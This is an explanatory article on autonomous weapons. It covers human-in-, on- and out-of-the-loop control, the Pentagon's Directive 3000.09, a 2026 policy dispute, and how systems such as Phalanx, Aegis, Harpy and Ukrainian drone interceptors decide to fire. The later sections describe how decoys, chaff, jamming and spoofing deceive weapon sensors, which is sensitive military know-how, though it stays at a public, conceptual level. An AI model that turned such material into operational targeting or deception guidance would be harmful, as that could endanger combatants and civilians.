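# Autonomous weapons with no human in the engagement loop, under time pressure and sensor deception

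## What is a weapon with no human in the engagement loop?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has switched it on, can select and attack a target without further human action. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, the United States has had fully autonomous weapons since 1979, when it fielded the Captor, a torpedo anchored to the seabed that launched itself once its sensors confirmed a designated target within range. The better-known examples are defences against missiles, aircraft and drones: the Phalanx gun on warships, the land-based Patriot missile system, and the Aegis combat system, which links a warship's radars to its missiles and has an autonomous mode, Auto-Special.

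Navies and armies took the person out of the firing decision because several missiles may arrive together, some faster than sound, and nobody can read a screen, think and press a button quickly enough to deal with them all. The lack of time also makes it harder for anyone to notice that the weapon has picked the wrong target.

### One drone, step by step

Suppose a small attack drone is flying towards an air base that has a radar and a gun. The first step is detection, when the radar receives an echo from the drone. After a few more echoes, the computer can estimate the object's position, speed and direction. It keeps updating this estimate, which operators call a track. In the next step, classification, the software compares the track with stored descriptions (most birds fly slower, an airliner flies higher, a friendly aircraft should answer a radio query) and attaches a label such as "hostile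 drone".

The system then checks whether the object is heading for something the gun protects, whether it is within range, and whether the settings permit fire in that direction. If all three conditions are met, the gun fires. In a larger defence, the computer might choose among several interceptors, which are the missiles, guns, drones or lasers that destroy an incoming object. The radar then scans again, and if the drone is still coming, the sequence repeats.

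The engagement loop is the repeated sequence of detecting, tracking, classifying, deciding, firing and checking. An engagement is one attack on one target, from the decision to fire until the weapon hits or misses, or somebody calls off the attack.

Most definitions of autonomous weapons describe the engagement loop with two verbs, "select" and "engage", but they differ on where selection ends and engagement begins. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) defines selection as the radar's identification of an object, and treats the judgement that its speed and direction make it a viable target as part of engagement. The Pentagon counts that judgement as part of selection.

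A person can have three different relations to the gun on the air base:

- The screen shows the drone and its label, and the gun waits until an operator approves the shot. The human is *in the loop*.
- The gun fires by itself while an operator watches the same screen with a means of stopping it. The human is *on the loop*.
- The gun fires by itself, and either nobody is watching or nobody could react before the shot. The human is *out of the loop*.

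### The Pentagon's categories

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials and critics cite as Directive 3000.09, sets out the official American vocabulary. It classifies weapons by who selects the target, and its categories correspond only roughly to the three everyday terms.

| Everyday term | The gun on the air base | Nearest category in Directive 3000.09 |
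|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Waits for an operator's approval | Semi-autonomous: engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected |
| Human on the loop | Fires unless an operator stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous: selects and engages by itself, but its design lets operators end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" |
| Human out of the loop | Fires, and nobody can stop it in time | Autonomous: once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator |

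"Semi-autonomous" is a looser term than "in the loop" because it includes homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, when the person who fired them may no longer be able to intervene. The Department of Defense relies on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that, when the seeker activates, the only targets in its view are those the operator chose. Even in the category with the most human control, then, it is not certain that the missile will hit a target the operator chose.

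The other two categories overlap. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* equates the directive's "autonomous" with human out of the loop. This works as shorthand, but the directive's definition expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, so the Pentagon calls a gun that fires by itself autonomous whether or not somebody is watching it.

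A weapon counts as supervised if it is designed to let an operator stop it before it does an unacceptable level of damage. Read literally, this definition could include a gun whose operator can stop it only after the first wrong engagement, provided that the Pentagon considers the damage up to then acceptable. The label matters because many supervised defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass.

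### When the veto comes too late

The veto window is the time between the machine's choice of a target and the last moment when a supervisor can still stop the engagement. Suppose the gun fires two seconds after the label "hostile drone" appears, and the operator needs five seconds to read the display, doubt it and press the stop button. The operator is out of the loop for that shot, despite having a screen, a button, training and formal authority. The same gun, with no change to its hardware, may leave a comfortable window for a slow drone at long range and none for a fast missile that appears late.

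The line between the second and third relations is therefore weak. *Warfare* treats the difference as one of degree and gives the example of a sentry gun. A commander can switch the gun off at any time, so in a sense a human can always intervene, but once active it selects and engages whatever moves in its area. The entry says that Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, may also allow human control, but that a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine".

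An off switch is still useful because a supervisor who cannot prevent the first mistaken shot may well prevent later ones. If the system is malfunctioning in an obvious way, that could save many lives. So "on the loop" can accurately describe a person's control over an hour of operation but not over a single engagement. A claim that a weapon has human supervision is hard to assess without knowing which of these it refers to and how fast the targets are.

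### The human who starts the loop

The article on The Cove draws a more radical conclusion. The campaign group Human Rights Watch describes human-out-of-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction", and the article argues that no such weapon exists. Even a landmine depends on human choices, because somebody designed the fuse to react to a certain weight and somebody else decided where to bury it. An anti-tank mine with a high enough trigger weight will not go off when a person steps on it. A modern sea mine can respond only to the acoustic, magnetic and pressure signature of one type of ship. People set these conditions beforehand, and the weapon does nothing until a person activates it. The article therefore proposes the name "human starts the loop".

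On this view, the important human decisions are where the weapon operates, when it is active and what class of object it may attack. Aegis crews already work this way. They set the parameters before they deploy, and use different ones in the confined Persian Gulf than far out in the Pacific. They also monitor the system in its automatic mode, but they know they may be too slow to interrupt it, so they concentrate on getting the settings right first. The article makes this argument only for time-critical engagements. Where operators have minutes or hours, as in the drone strikes of the time, it argues that a human must be in the loop.

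This wording is more accurate than the phrase it replaces, but it is not fully reassuring, because the person who starts the loop does not know which object will enter it. An Aegis crew that authorises fire on anything fast, low and closing has approved a description. When an object matches that description hours later, nobody has considered whether it is a missile or a friendly jet with a dead radio. The US Department of Defense's definitions support this objection. They count a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a "specific target group" that an operator can select, but they exclude a general class of targets and even a specific type, such as one model of aircraft. By that standard, choosing a class in advance does not count as selecting a target.

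*Warfare* suggests that the person who chose to use the weapon is a better candidate for responsibility than the weapon itself, but concedes that it may seem unfair to blame someone for a machine's unpredictable act when they made their decision much earlier.

The strength of the objection depends on how well the person could foresee what the weapon would encounter. On an empty stretch of ocean in wartime, a rule about fast, low, approaching objects may be nearly as good as judging each one individually, but in crowded airspace it is much worse.

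### How an opponent can exploit the settings

An opponent can also deliberately defeat the forecast by making an object match a description it should not match, or fail to match one it should. Four terms cover most of the consequences.

*Spoofing* means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it processes as real. For example, counterfeit satellite-navigation signals can make an aircraft's navigation system calculate the wrong position.

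*Jamming* means drowning out a signal so that the receiver cannot pick it up. It takes information away, where spoofing supplies false information.

A *decoy* is a physical object that looks like a target to a sensor, such as a cheap drone with the radar echo of a much larger aircraft. It can fool the system and also use up interceptors.

*Identification friend or foe* (IFF) uses coded radio questions and replies to identify friendly aircraft. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. But a friendly aircraft may seem silent because its equipment is broken or switched off, or because jamming has blocked its reply, so silence is only weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

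In a glossary entry, the Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of weapon "failure", alongside human error and software faults. In the department's terms, a gun has therefore failed if a false signal makes it fire at the wrong object, even if its software works exactly as written. Under the same entry, reducing failures means bringing unintended engagements down to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not minimizing risk by never firing.

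### The dispute of 2026

Such definitions mostly interested specialists until early 2026, when the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls unprecedented coercive actions. In a statement quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence but argued that today's most advanced AI systems were too unreliable to power them. Much of the dispute therefore depended on what "fully autonomous" means. On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 by early September. A week later Senator Ruben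 Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if a hasty revision compressed testing or curtailed human judgement (Gallego, 2026).

Officials have not made the vocabulary clearer. A Defense Department official told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such rule, and it defines a whole category of weapons by the absence of further operator input. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that American policy does not forbid these weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The official's statement makes sense only if the person who switches the weapon on counts as being in the loop. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting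 Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, a targeting doctrine that the military revised in April describes current practice as "human in the loop" and anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Defensive guns and missiles have operated in much the same way for decades.

The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* finds the definitions "not adequately precise" because many existing weapons, such as a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, fit several categories depending on their operating mode. This criticism is fair in public debate. It applies less to the Pentagon's review process, because there the Department of Defense treats a weapon as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is supposed to act autonomously.

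*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a harder case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. This looks like a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't specify whether the drones may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Tan thinks this would arguably break the chain of human judgement that began with the original selection. He wants the Pentagon to keep its categories and specify how tightly a target group must be bounded.

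The vaguest requirement is that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tan reports that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 as deliberate, arguing that the right level changes with the environment. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that its drafters wanted a text that could adapt to new technology. That aim is reasonable for a policy that has to cover both a gun used as a ship's last defense and a drone on a long patrol, but the wording gives outsiders no way to tell when a weapon fails to meet the requirement.

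Congress has tried to define the phrase. According to Liang, the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require that operators can supervise a system and have a way to intervene or terminate, that fail-safes permit manual control, and that the system gives its controllers adequate monitoring data and keeps records of how it selected targets. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. NOTUS judges that even the Senate text falls short of specifying what human judgement would look like. For example, the provisions Liang lists require a means of intervening but set no minimum time in which to use it, so a gun that gives its operator two seconds to veto an engagement could satisfy all of them.

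A separate House bill of 17 July would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous weapon, as quoted in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because of the "or", a supervisor who only watches the weapon would meet this requirement, even without approving its use of force. The bill would exempt missile defence systems, where humans often have the least time to veto an engagement.

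## How does an autonomous interceptor decide to fire?

A defence that fires without approval needs a test to separate its targets from everything else in the sky. The Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system rely largely on how an object moves. Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars, relies on the signals they transmit. The newest drone interceptors compare camera images with patterns that software has learned from earlier footage.

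| Design | What it senses | What passes the test | Who sets the test | Who can stop the shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Radar echoes near the ship | An object approaching at a set range of speeds that could hit the ship | The designers; the crew can adjust the speed limits | The crew, if there is time |
| Aegis in automatic mode | Radar tracks and IFF replies | A track that matches a rule | The crew, in advance | The crew, if there is time |
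| Harpy | Radar transmissions | A signal from a listed class of radar | The people who program it before launch | Nobody after launch |
| Drone interceptors | Usually a radar cue, then camera images | An image that resembles the drones in the training footage | The developers, through their choice of footage | Usually an operator, who must first approve the target |

### Phalanx

Phalanx is a six-barrelled gun that American warships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. Its mount also holds two radar antennas and a computer. The system needs little from the ship except electricity and cooling water, so it can keep working after the ship is damaged.

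The search radar measures each object's distance, direction, height, speed and heading. The computer discards anything moving away. If an object is approaching, the computer calculates whether it is on course to hit the ship or could still turn to do so, and checks that its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum. If the object meets these criteria, the mount turns to face it, and at about 8 kilometres a narrower, more precise tracking radar takes over. The computer then waits until a burst has the best chance of hitting. At about 2 kilometres the system either fires the gun or recommends that the operator fire, depending on the mode the crew has chosen. The gun fires 75 rounds a second, and the radar follows the outgoing rounds so that the computer can correct the aim during the burst.

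This leaves a person very little time. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, takes 20 seconds to get from 8 kilometres to 2, and would hit the ship less than seven seconds later. At 700 metres per second, the crew would have about nine seconds before the gun fired, when the missile would be three seconds away.

The test depends only on motion. Phalanx doesn't use IFF, the coded reply that identifies friendly aircraft, so a friendly jet that flies towards the ship at the right speed passes the test just as a missile would. Motion is still good evidence in the setting the gun was made for, because little besides a missile flies fast and straight at a warship during a war, and a navy can warn its own pilots to keep clear.

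Slow targets are harder because a propeller-driven attack drone flies about as fast as a light aircraft. The crew can lower the minimum speed, but a setting that includes the drone also includes the aircraft. The current American version has an infrared camera that lets an operator identify an object, but only if there is time to look.

The crew also decides whether the gun is active. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby, because nobody expected an attack.

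### Aegis

Aegis defends a much larger area with missiles, and its crew writes the test for firing. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) traces the automation of American air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and the later fear of atomic attack from the air. The early computers combined radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each one, and the operators gave the orders. Aegis and the land-based Patriot, which arrived in the 1980s, added an automatic mode for raids too large for operators to handle.

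Suppose an Aegis crew writes a rule to fire on any track that approaches from the north below 100 metres, moves faster than 250 metres per second, and does not answer an IFF query (the numbers are invented). In automatic mode, the computer compares every track with the rule and launches a missile at each one that matches, without anyone approving the individual launches.

Every condition in the rule involves a trade-off. If the crew deletes "from the north", the ship can respond to an attack from an unexpected side, but it may fire on friendly aircraft returning from the south. The height limit protects high-flying airliners, but it also excludes a missile at 120 metres. Requiring that a target give no IFF reply protects friendly aircraft, but only those whose IFF equipment works. Phalanx cannot make this check.

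Once the mode is on, the crew only supervises. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, acknowledge that the operators of such defences may be too slow to prevent an inappropriate engagement. The paper adds that the operators are on the same ship or base as the weapon, so they can physically disable it if the software malfunctions or an attacker takes it over.

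Work says that crews can also quickly return both Aegis and Patriot from automatic mode to human control, which he considers especially important when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended airspace. To determine how much control humans had over a particular shot, an investigator would therefore need to know the mode and the rules in force at that moment.

### At least 30 countries

Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with supervised autonomous defences, including Chile, Egypt, India, Norway, China, Russia and the United States. Many of these weapons defend ships or bases. Others, such as Russia's Arena and Israel's Trophy, sit on armoured vehicles and shoot down rockets or missiles just before they hit.

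The number of countries with a working system may have been slightly below 30 when the list was compiled. The paper's introduction says that these countries "have" such defences, but its list of exactly 30 names covers countries that "employ or have in development" at least one. South Africa is on the list, but the paper's appendix of selected examples mentions it only as the place where the Swedish company Saab was making a vehicle defence due in 2015. The figure is also more than ten years old and predates the drone interceptors of the war in Ukraine.

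According to Scharre and Horowitz, militaries had used these defences narrowly, to protect bases and crewed vehicles by firing at missiles, rockets and aircraft rather than at people. One possible exception was a South Korean sentry robot with a gun, intended for the border with North Korea. Scharre and Horowitz found conflicting accounts of whether it could fire at a person without authorisation.

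### Harpy

Harpy searches for its targets, whereas Phalanx and Aegis wait for something to approach the place they defend. It is a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that flies a search pattern over an area until it finds a target. Its sensor picks up radar transmissions, and if a signal meets its criteria, Harpy dives on the radar and destroys it. The people who launch it know the class of target and the area, but not which radar it will hit.

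Scharre and Horowitz compare Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. They point out that a loitering munition may have no better sensor or software than an ordinary homing missile, but it stays in the air longer. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so a crew must fire it at a radar they already know about or probably waste it. Harpy can fly 500 kilometres at up to 185 kilometres per hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours in the air. That is long enough to search for a target without a person finding it first, which makes Harpy autonomous in their sense of the word.

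An air-defence radar has a distinctive signal, so Harpy arguably has better evidence than Phalanx of what its target is, but it has much weaker evidence that attacking is justified. An object flying straight at a warship is behaving like a threat, whereas a radar that switches on somewhere in a large search area may be threatening nobody at that moment. The signal is also the same whether the radar is in an empty field or next to a school. Phalanx's crew can at least watch the few kilometres of sea around the ship.

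The United States has been wary of weapons that search for their own targets. According to Work, US designers allowed these weapons to attack only what matched a library of approved targets, and limited the area and duration of the search. One such weapon, LOCAAS, was meant to search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It worked in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders worried that the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially if the search covered more ground or lasted longer. A data link to a human operator could have reduced that risk, but Work says it would have cost more and introduced a new vulnerability.

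Captor, the seabed torpedo launcher that the Navy did field, had an easier task. It listened for submarines and ignored surface ships, no civilian traffic moved at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were, so a fairly crude test was good enough.

### Drone interceptors

Ukraine now shoots down many Russian attack drones, above all the Iranian-designed Shahed, with small, cheap drones of its own. One reason to automate these interceptors is speed. According to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026), faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Another reason is a shortage of pilots with the skill to steer one drone into another in mid-air. The Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall says trained operators are its main bottleneck.

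Typically a radar detects the incoming drone, the interceptor takes off toward it and finds it with a camera, and a person or software steers the interceptor into it. Engineers can automate each of these stages separately, so the word "autonomous" in an announcement may refer to almost any of them. The most important distinction is whether the software chooses the target itself or homes in on one that a person chose.

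Many of Ukraine's attack drones have the more modest capability. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes a function called "target lock". A pilot marks a target on the video feed, and if Russian jamming then cuts the link, the software keeps the drone on course for the last few seconds. Because the pilot has already chosen the target, the software does not have to judge what is worth attacking, though it can still lose the target or drift on to something nearby.

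Newer interceptors automate more of the engagement. *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* reports that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, claims one company has automated 95 percent of the process, from launch to the destruction of a Shahed, and has tested the system in combat in the Kharkiv region. He says an operator still watches the targets move, selects one and orders the strike. The interceptor then flies to the target, recognises it as a Shahed and locks on. Because the operator selects the target, this would be a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions.

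SkyFall's P1-Sun Long also needs a person's approval to attack. UNIAN's *Дрони почнуть боротися з дронами*, which relays a New York Times report, describes a demonstration in which the software detected a mock Shahed long before the pilot did. The operator then only has to confirm the attack, and the drone guides itself. SkyFall says its interceptors are already in combat use. The demonstration suggests that the software is good at spotting drones, but the pilot's approval is a weaker check if he can't yet make out the object, because he is then relying mostly on the software's label.

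In October 2026 the American company Powerus advertised a further step towards autonomy. Military Times' *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors* (2026) reports how the company's president, Brett Velicovich, described three versions of its Guardian interceptor. A pilot flies Guardian 1 by hand. Guardian 2 launches towards a drone that a radar has detected, but a person has to steer it through the final attack. Guardian 3, the new version, launches when the radar cues it, then uses AI to find and strike the target. Velicovich says this will "take the human error out of it", and argues that countries without Ukraine's large force of experienced drone pilots need such a weapon.

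It is not clear from this description who decides that the radar has found an enemy drone, because "fully autonomous" could mean two things. If an operator looks at the radar track and approves the launch, Guardian 3 is a very capable homing weapon. If the radar's cue launches it without approval, the machine is choosing the target.

There is also little independent evidence that Guardian 3 works. The Military Times article gives no test results for it. In April, Powerus (2026) announced that the US Air Force had placed a limited order for Guardian-2 after a successful demonstration. An order is stronger evidence than marketing material, but this one is for Guardian-2, which a person steers into the target.

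### Has a machine chosen its own targets in combat?

Officially, Ukraine does not use weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the country even prohibits using AI in the final stage of an interception. This seems to conflict with Fedorov's account, in which the software handles that stage. Perhaps the rule covers only the decision to attack, not the steering.

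The same article discusses a claim that Ukraine broke with its official position around mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that ten drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human input in the final decision. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim, which comes from one person in the industry. According to the article, drones that operate without a link may leave no video or operator logs to check.

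The evidence about a Russian drone, the V2U, is better. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat and has kept using it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but no communication equipment through which an operator could control the drones. The missing radio shows that nobody could have called the drone off, but not that the drone chose its target, since a cruise missile can also fly to programmed coordinates without a radio. The case that the drones chose their own targets depends on the computer and on how they behaved in battle, and the analysis comes from the country they were attacking, so CSIS's "likely" seems about right.

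The V2U is an attack drone, though, and the Ukrainian interceptors that Fedorov and SkyFall describe both wait for a person to choose or confirm the target. Ukraine also uses AI and computer vision on more than a dozen anti-aircraft gun turrets near Kyiv, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). As with Guardian 3, it isn't clear from a label like "AI-guided" who approves the shot.

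### The Swedish test

TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a January 2026 demonstration by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors and the startup Scaleout Systems. A small drone flew over a snowy Swedish test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People set the mission's parameters and pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene.

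In a Florida test that same month, a person made the choice that software had made in Sweden. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, one operator assigned targets to three drones and authorised the strikes, and the drones then hit three separate targets.

Autonomous target selection was not new. TechRadar points out that Harpy has been able to attack radars at unknown locations since the 1990s. But Harpy's target broadcasts a signal, while the Swedish drone had to recognise a silent vehicle from camera images and compare it with other candidates, using a small onboard computer.

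The ranking works differently from Phalanx's test. Phalanx doesn't fire if no track meets its criteria, but a ranking always produces a top candidate, even if every candidate is a bad one, unless the designers also set a minimum score. In Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), which seems to describe a separate test in the same winter, the company says that users can configure the priorities for each mission and that the software updates its ranked list as new objects come into view. So people decide beforehand what counts as valuable, much as an Aegis crew writes its rules, but the software decides which objects belong in each category.

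The demonstration is weaker evidence of the system's independence than it may seem. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* says that the drone completed its mission without needing communication, but TechRadar reports that it was connected throughout. The test therefore shows that the software could do the job without help, but it doesn't show how the software would behave if a jammer cut the link and the standby pilot couldn't take over.

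Tom's Hardware puts the reconnaissance at about 200 seconds and the whole mission at under 320. The target was an engineering vehicle that posed no immediate threat, so with a working link, a pilot could probably have looked at it and approved or rejected it. The argument for removing the person here is that an enemy may jam the link, not that a person would be too slow.

One flight also can't establish a success rate. BAE's own release about the event doesn't mention the strike, and Tom's Hardware reports no official NATO order and no combat use.

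### Written rules and learned recognition

The software learns to recognise a Shahed or an armoured vehicle from example images, without anyone writing rules for how it looks from every angle. Developers collect and label the images, and a training procedure adjusts the software's many internal numbers until its labels mostly match theirs. Given a new image, the software returns a label and a score for how strongly the image matches that label.

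A written rule is easier to inspect than learned recognition. An engineer who knows the Phalanx criteria can work out in advance what the gun will do with an object at a given speed, distance and heading, but can't work out how an image-recognition program will label a new photograph by reading the numbers inside it. Scharre and Horowitz note that some people reserve the word "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour is not directly predictable from their code, and call rule-based machines "automated". In this sense, an interceptor with learned recognition may be more autonomous than Phalanx even if a person approves each of its targets and nobody approves Phalanx's.

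An engineer can learn from reading a rule what the weapon will do with a track, but not whether the track is accurate. If a crew has many rules active at once, it may also be hard to see how they will interact.

The two approaches also fail differently in situations their designers did not foresee. Phalanx applies its rule literally, so a friendly jet that flies like a missile passes the test, and a new kind of attack drone that flies below the minimum speed fails it. The gun cannot detect that either case is unusual. But people can predict these errors from the rule, and once they notice one, they can often fix it by changing a number.

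Recognition software trained on images classifies an object by its resemblance to those images. It can recognise a known drone in an unusual position without anyone having written a rule for that view. If an object is unlike anything in the training images, the software may detect nothing or give the object a familiar label with a high score, even when no enemy is trying to fool it. Developers have to test the software to find out how it will respond, and the results are only informative about conditions similar to those in the test.

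SkyFall says it trained its software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions. These provide many realistic examples of enemy drones, but they would be less useful for teaching the software to leave other things alone, such as a light aircraft or a friendly drone with a similar shape, unless the developers added plenty of examples of those too.

Scaleout acknowledges the problem, reporting that heavy fog challenged its detection models during the test and that Arctic conditions, camouflage and new types of target will degrade their performance. This admission is more credible than the company's claims of success because it had no commercial reason to invent it, although it also sells a product for updating the models.

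Work is more optimistic about AI. He cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people made most of those mistakes. He expects AI to improve identification in some areas, including air defence, but warns commanders about its "brittleness" in unexpected circumstances. The Afghan figures show that human judgement is a poor standard of safety, but they don't measure how often a learned system would have been wrong in the same situations, so they don't show that AI would do better.

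Designers can also combine the two methods. An interceptor could fire only at an object that moves like an attack drone on radar and then looks like one on camera. A bird might pass the first check and fail the second. Requiring both should cause fewer mistaken attacks than either check alone but let more real attackers through, because a drone escapes if it fails either one. The combination would help much less with a friendly drone that has the same speed and shape as the enemy's, since that drone would pass both checks.

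Learned recognition also changes who controls the test. An Aegis crew that changes a rule knows what it has changed. Scaleout describes a system in which ground stations train on images their units collect, the software merges the results into a shared model, and updated models can go out to whole swarms "without manual intervention". A unit could benefit from another unit's encounter with a new kind of camouflage, but its drones might also recognise targets differently from one day to the next, and no one in the unit would be able to say how. Small Wars Journal points out that military procurement assumes an institution will write the rules for a weapon, buy it and then maintain it, and has little provision for a weapon whose capabilities change with a software update a week later.

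## How can a weapon's sensors be deceived?

A radar measures echoes, a camera measures light, and a navigation receiver measures the timing of radio signals. The software has to infer hostility from these measurements by looking for features that hostile objects usually have, and an opponent can fake or hide those features.

The table sorts these deceptions by the error they cause.

| Error | Sensors most exposed | Why the false input passes the test | Best public evidence |
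|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a target that is not there | Radar, heat sensor, camera | The decoy has the few features that the test checks | Field: decoy drones in Ukraine |
| Missing a real target | Camera, heat sensor | The target no longer resembles the stored or learned images | Field: tyres on bombers, effect unproven. Physical test: US Marines |
| Taking a friend or civilian for an enemy | IFF, radar | A jammed or broken transponder is as silent as an enemy | Mostly accidents |
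| Getting a position wrong | Satellite navigation, camera | The software calculates the position correctly from a false measurement | Field: missiles over Ukraine. Physical test: camera drones |

### A target that is not there

A radar calculates an object's distance from the time an echo takes to return, its direction from where the antenna points, and its speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. Anything that sends back suitable energy at a suitable moment therefore registers as an object. Since the Second World War, aircraft and ships have released chaff, clouds of thin strips that reflect radar well. In 1991 an American frigate's Phalanx gun fired at some. Some electronic-warfare transmitters record a radar's pulse and return altered copies of it. If the copies shift plausibly from one scan to the next, the radar's computer joins them into a track of an object that doesn't exist.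 Outsiders can be confident that this works in principle, but not about how often it succeeds, because armed forces rarely publish how well it works against modern radars.

Heat sensors have a similar weakness. Early heat-seeking missiles steered towards the hottest thing in view, so a burning flare could pull them away from an aircraft's engine. Newer seekers form a picture from differences in heat and can use shape to tell a flare from an aircraft. But an opponent can also fake a shape. Russia painted the outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at its Engels-2 bomber base, most likely to lure imaging seekers away from the real aircraft, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*.

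Decoy drones are much better documented. In August 2024 Russia began sending cheap drones called Gerbera and Parody into Ukraine alongside its Shahed attack drones. The Gerbera has a light foam airframe. DroneXL's *Russia Intensifies Drone Warfare* (2024) reports that the Parody is smaller and cheaper than a Shahed but imitates its radar signature. In Ukrinform's *AP*, a summary of an Associated Press report, the Ukrainian air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat says, "For us, it's just a point on the radar". The point has a speed, a direction and an altitude, but he says the air force cannot identify the exact target in flight. Because the radar shows only these few values, a decoy can pass for a Shahed by roughly matching them.

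The Associated Press reported in late 2024 that decoys made up most of an incoming swarm, but later estimates are lower. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 5,131 drones launched that December, of which 3,065 were strike drones, so decoys made up 40 percent. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, gives 38 percent for the same month and total. For April 2026, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* lists 4,335 Shahed-type strike drones among 6,583 launches, so decoys made up at most 34 percent. Militarnyi's *OSINT* reports an independent analyst's estimate of 30 to 40 percent for May, and Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the share in large attacks at 35 to 40 percent.

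These figures agree well, but several originate with the Ukrainian air force, so they are not independent confirmations. The exact counts are also a little surprising if nobody can identify a drone in flight. Presumably the air force classifies many of the drones afterwards, based on wreckage and how they behaved. "Between a third and two-fifths" is probably as precise as the evidence allows.

The time and ammunition that the defence spends on decoys are harder to estimate. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation reports that Ukraine intercepted 81 percent of the drones in December, or about 4,100. If it stopped decoys and strike drones at the same rate, roughly 1,600 of those were decoys. Each of these interceptions took someone's time, and many used ammunition, though Ihnat says the air force also stops drones by jamming, which uses none.

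How much money a decoy costs the defenders depends on what they fire at it. Romanenko (2026), in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*, reports the air force's claim that interceptor drones accounted for about 30 percent of the drones destroyed by the end of winter. Losing a cheap interceptor to a decoy is tolerable, but losing a Patriot missile to one would be a very poor trade, and Ukraine is already short of Patriots.

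According to Militarnyi, some decoys also carry reconnaissance equipment and help to locate Ukrainian radars, so the defence can reveal its radars' positions just by searching for these decoys.

Even a camera that labelled every Gerbera correctly would solve only part of this problem. Ihnat warns, in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*, that Gerberas can carry explosives, and UNITED24 Media's *Gerbera Drone Was a Decoy* reports that Russia has used the same airframe for attack and for gathering electronic intelligence. A Gerbera that came down in February 2026 had a mounting for a smaller attack drone. A defence therefore can't safely ignore drones identified as Gerberas, and a rule to ignore them would invite Russia to arm more of them.

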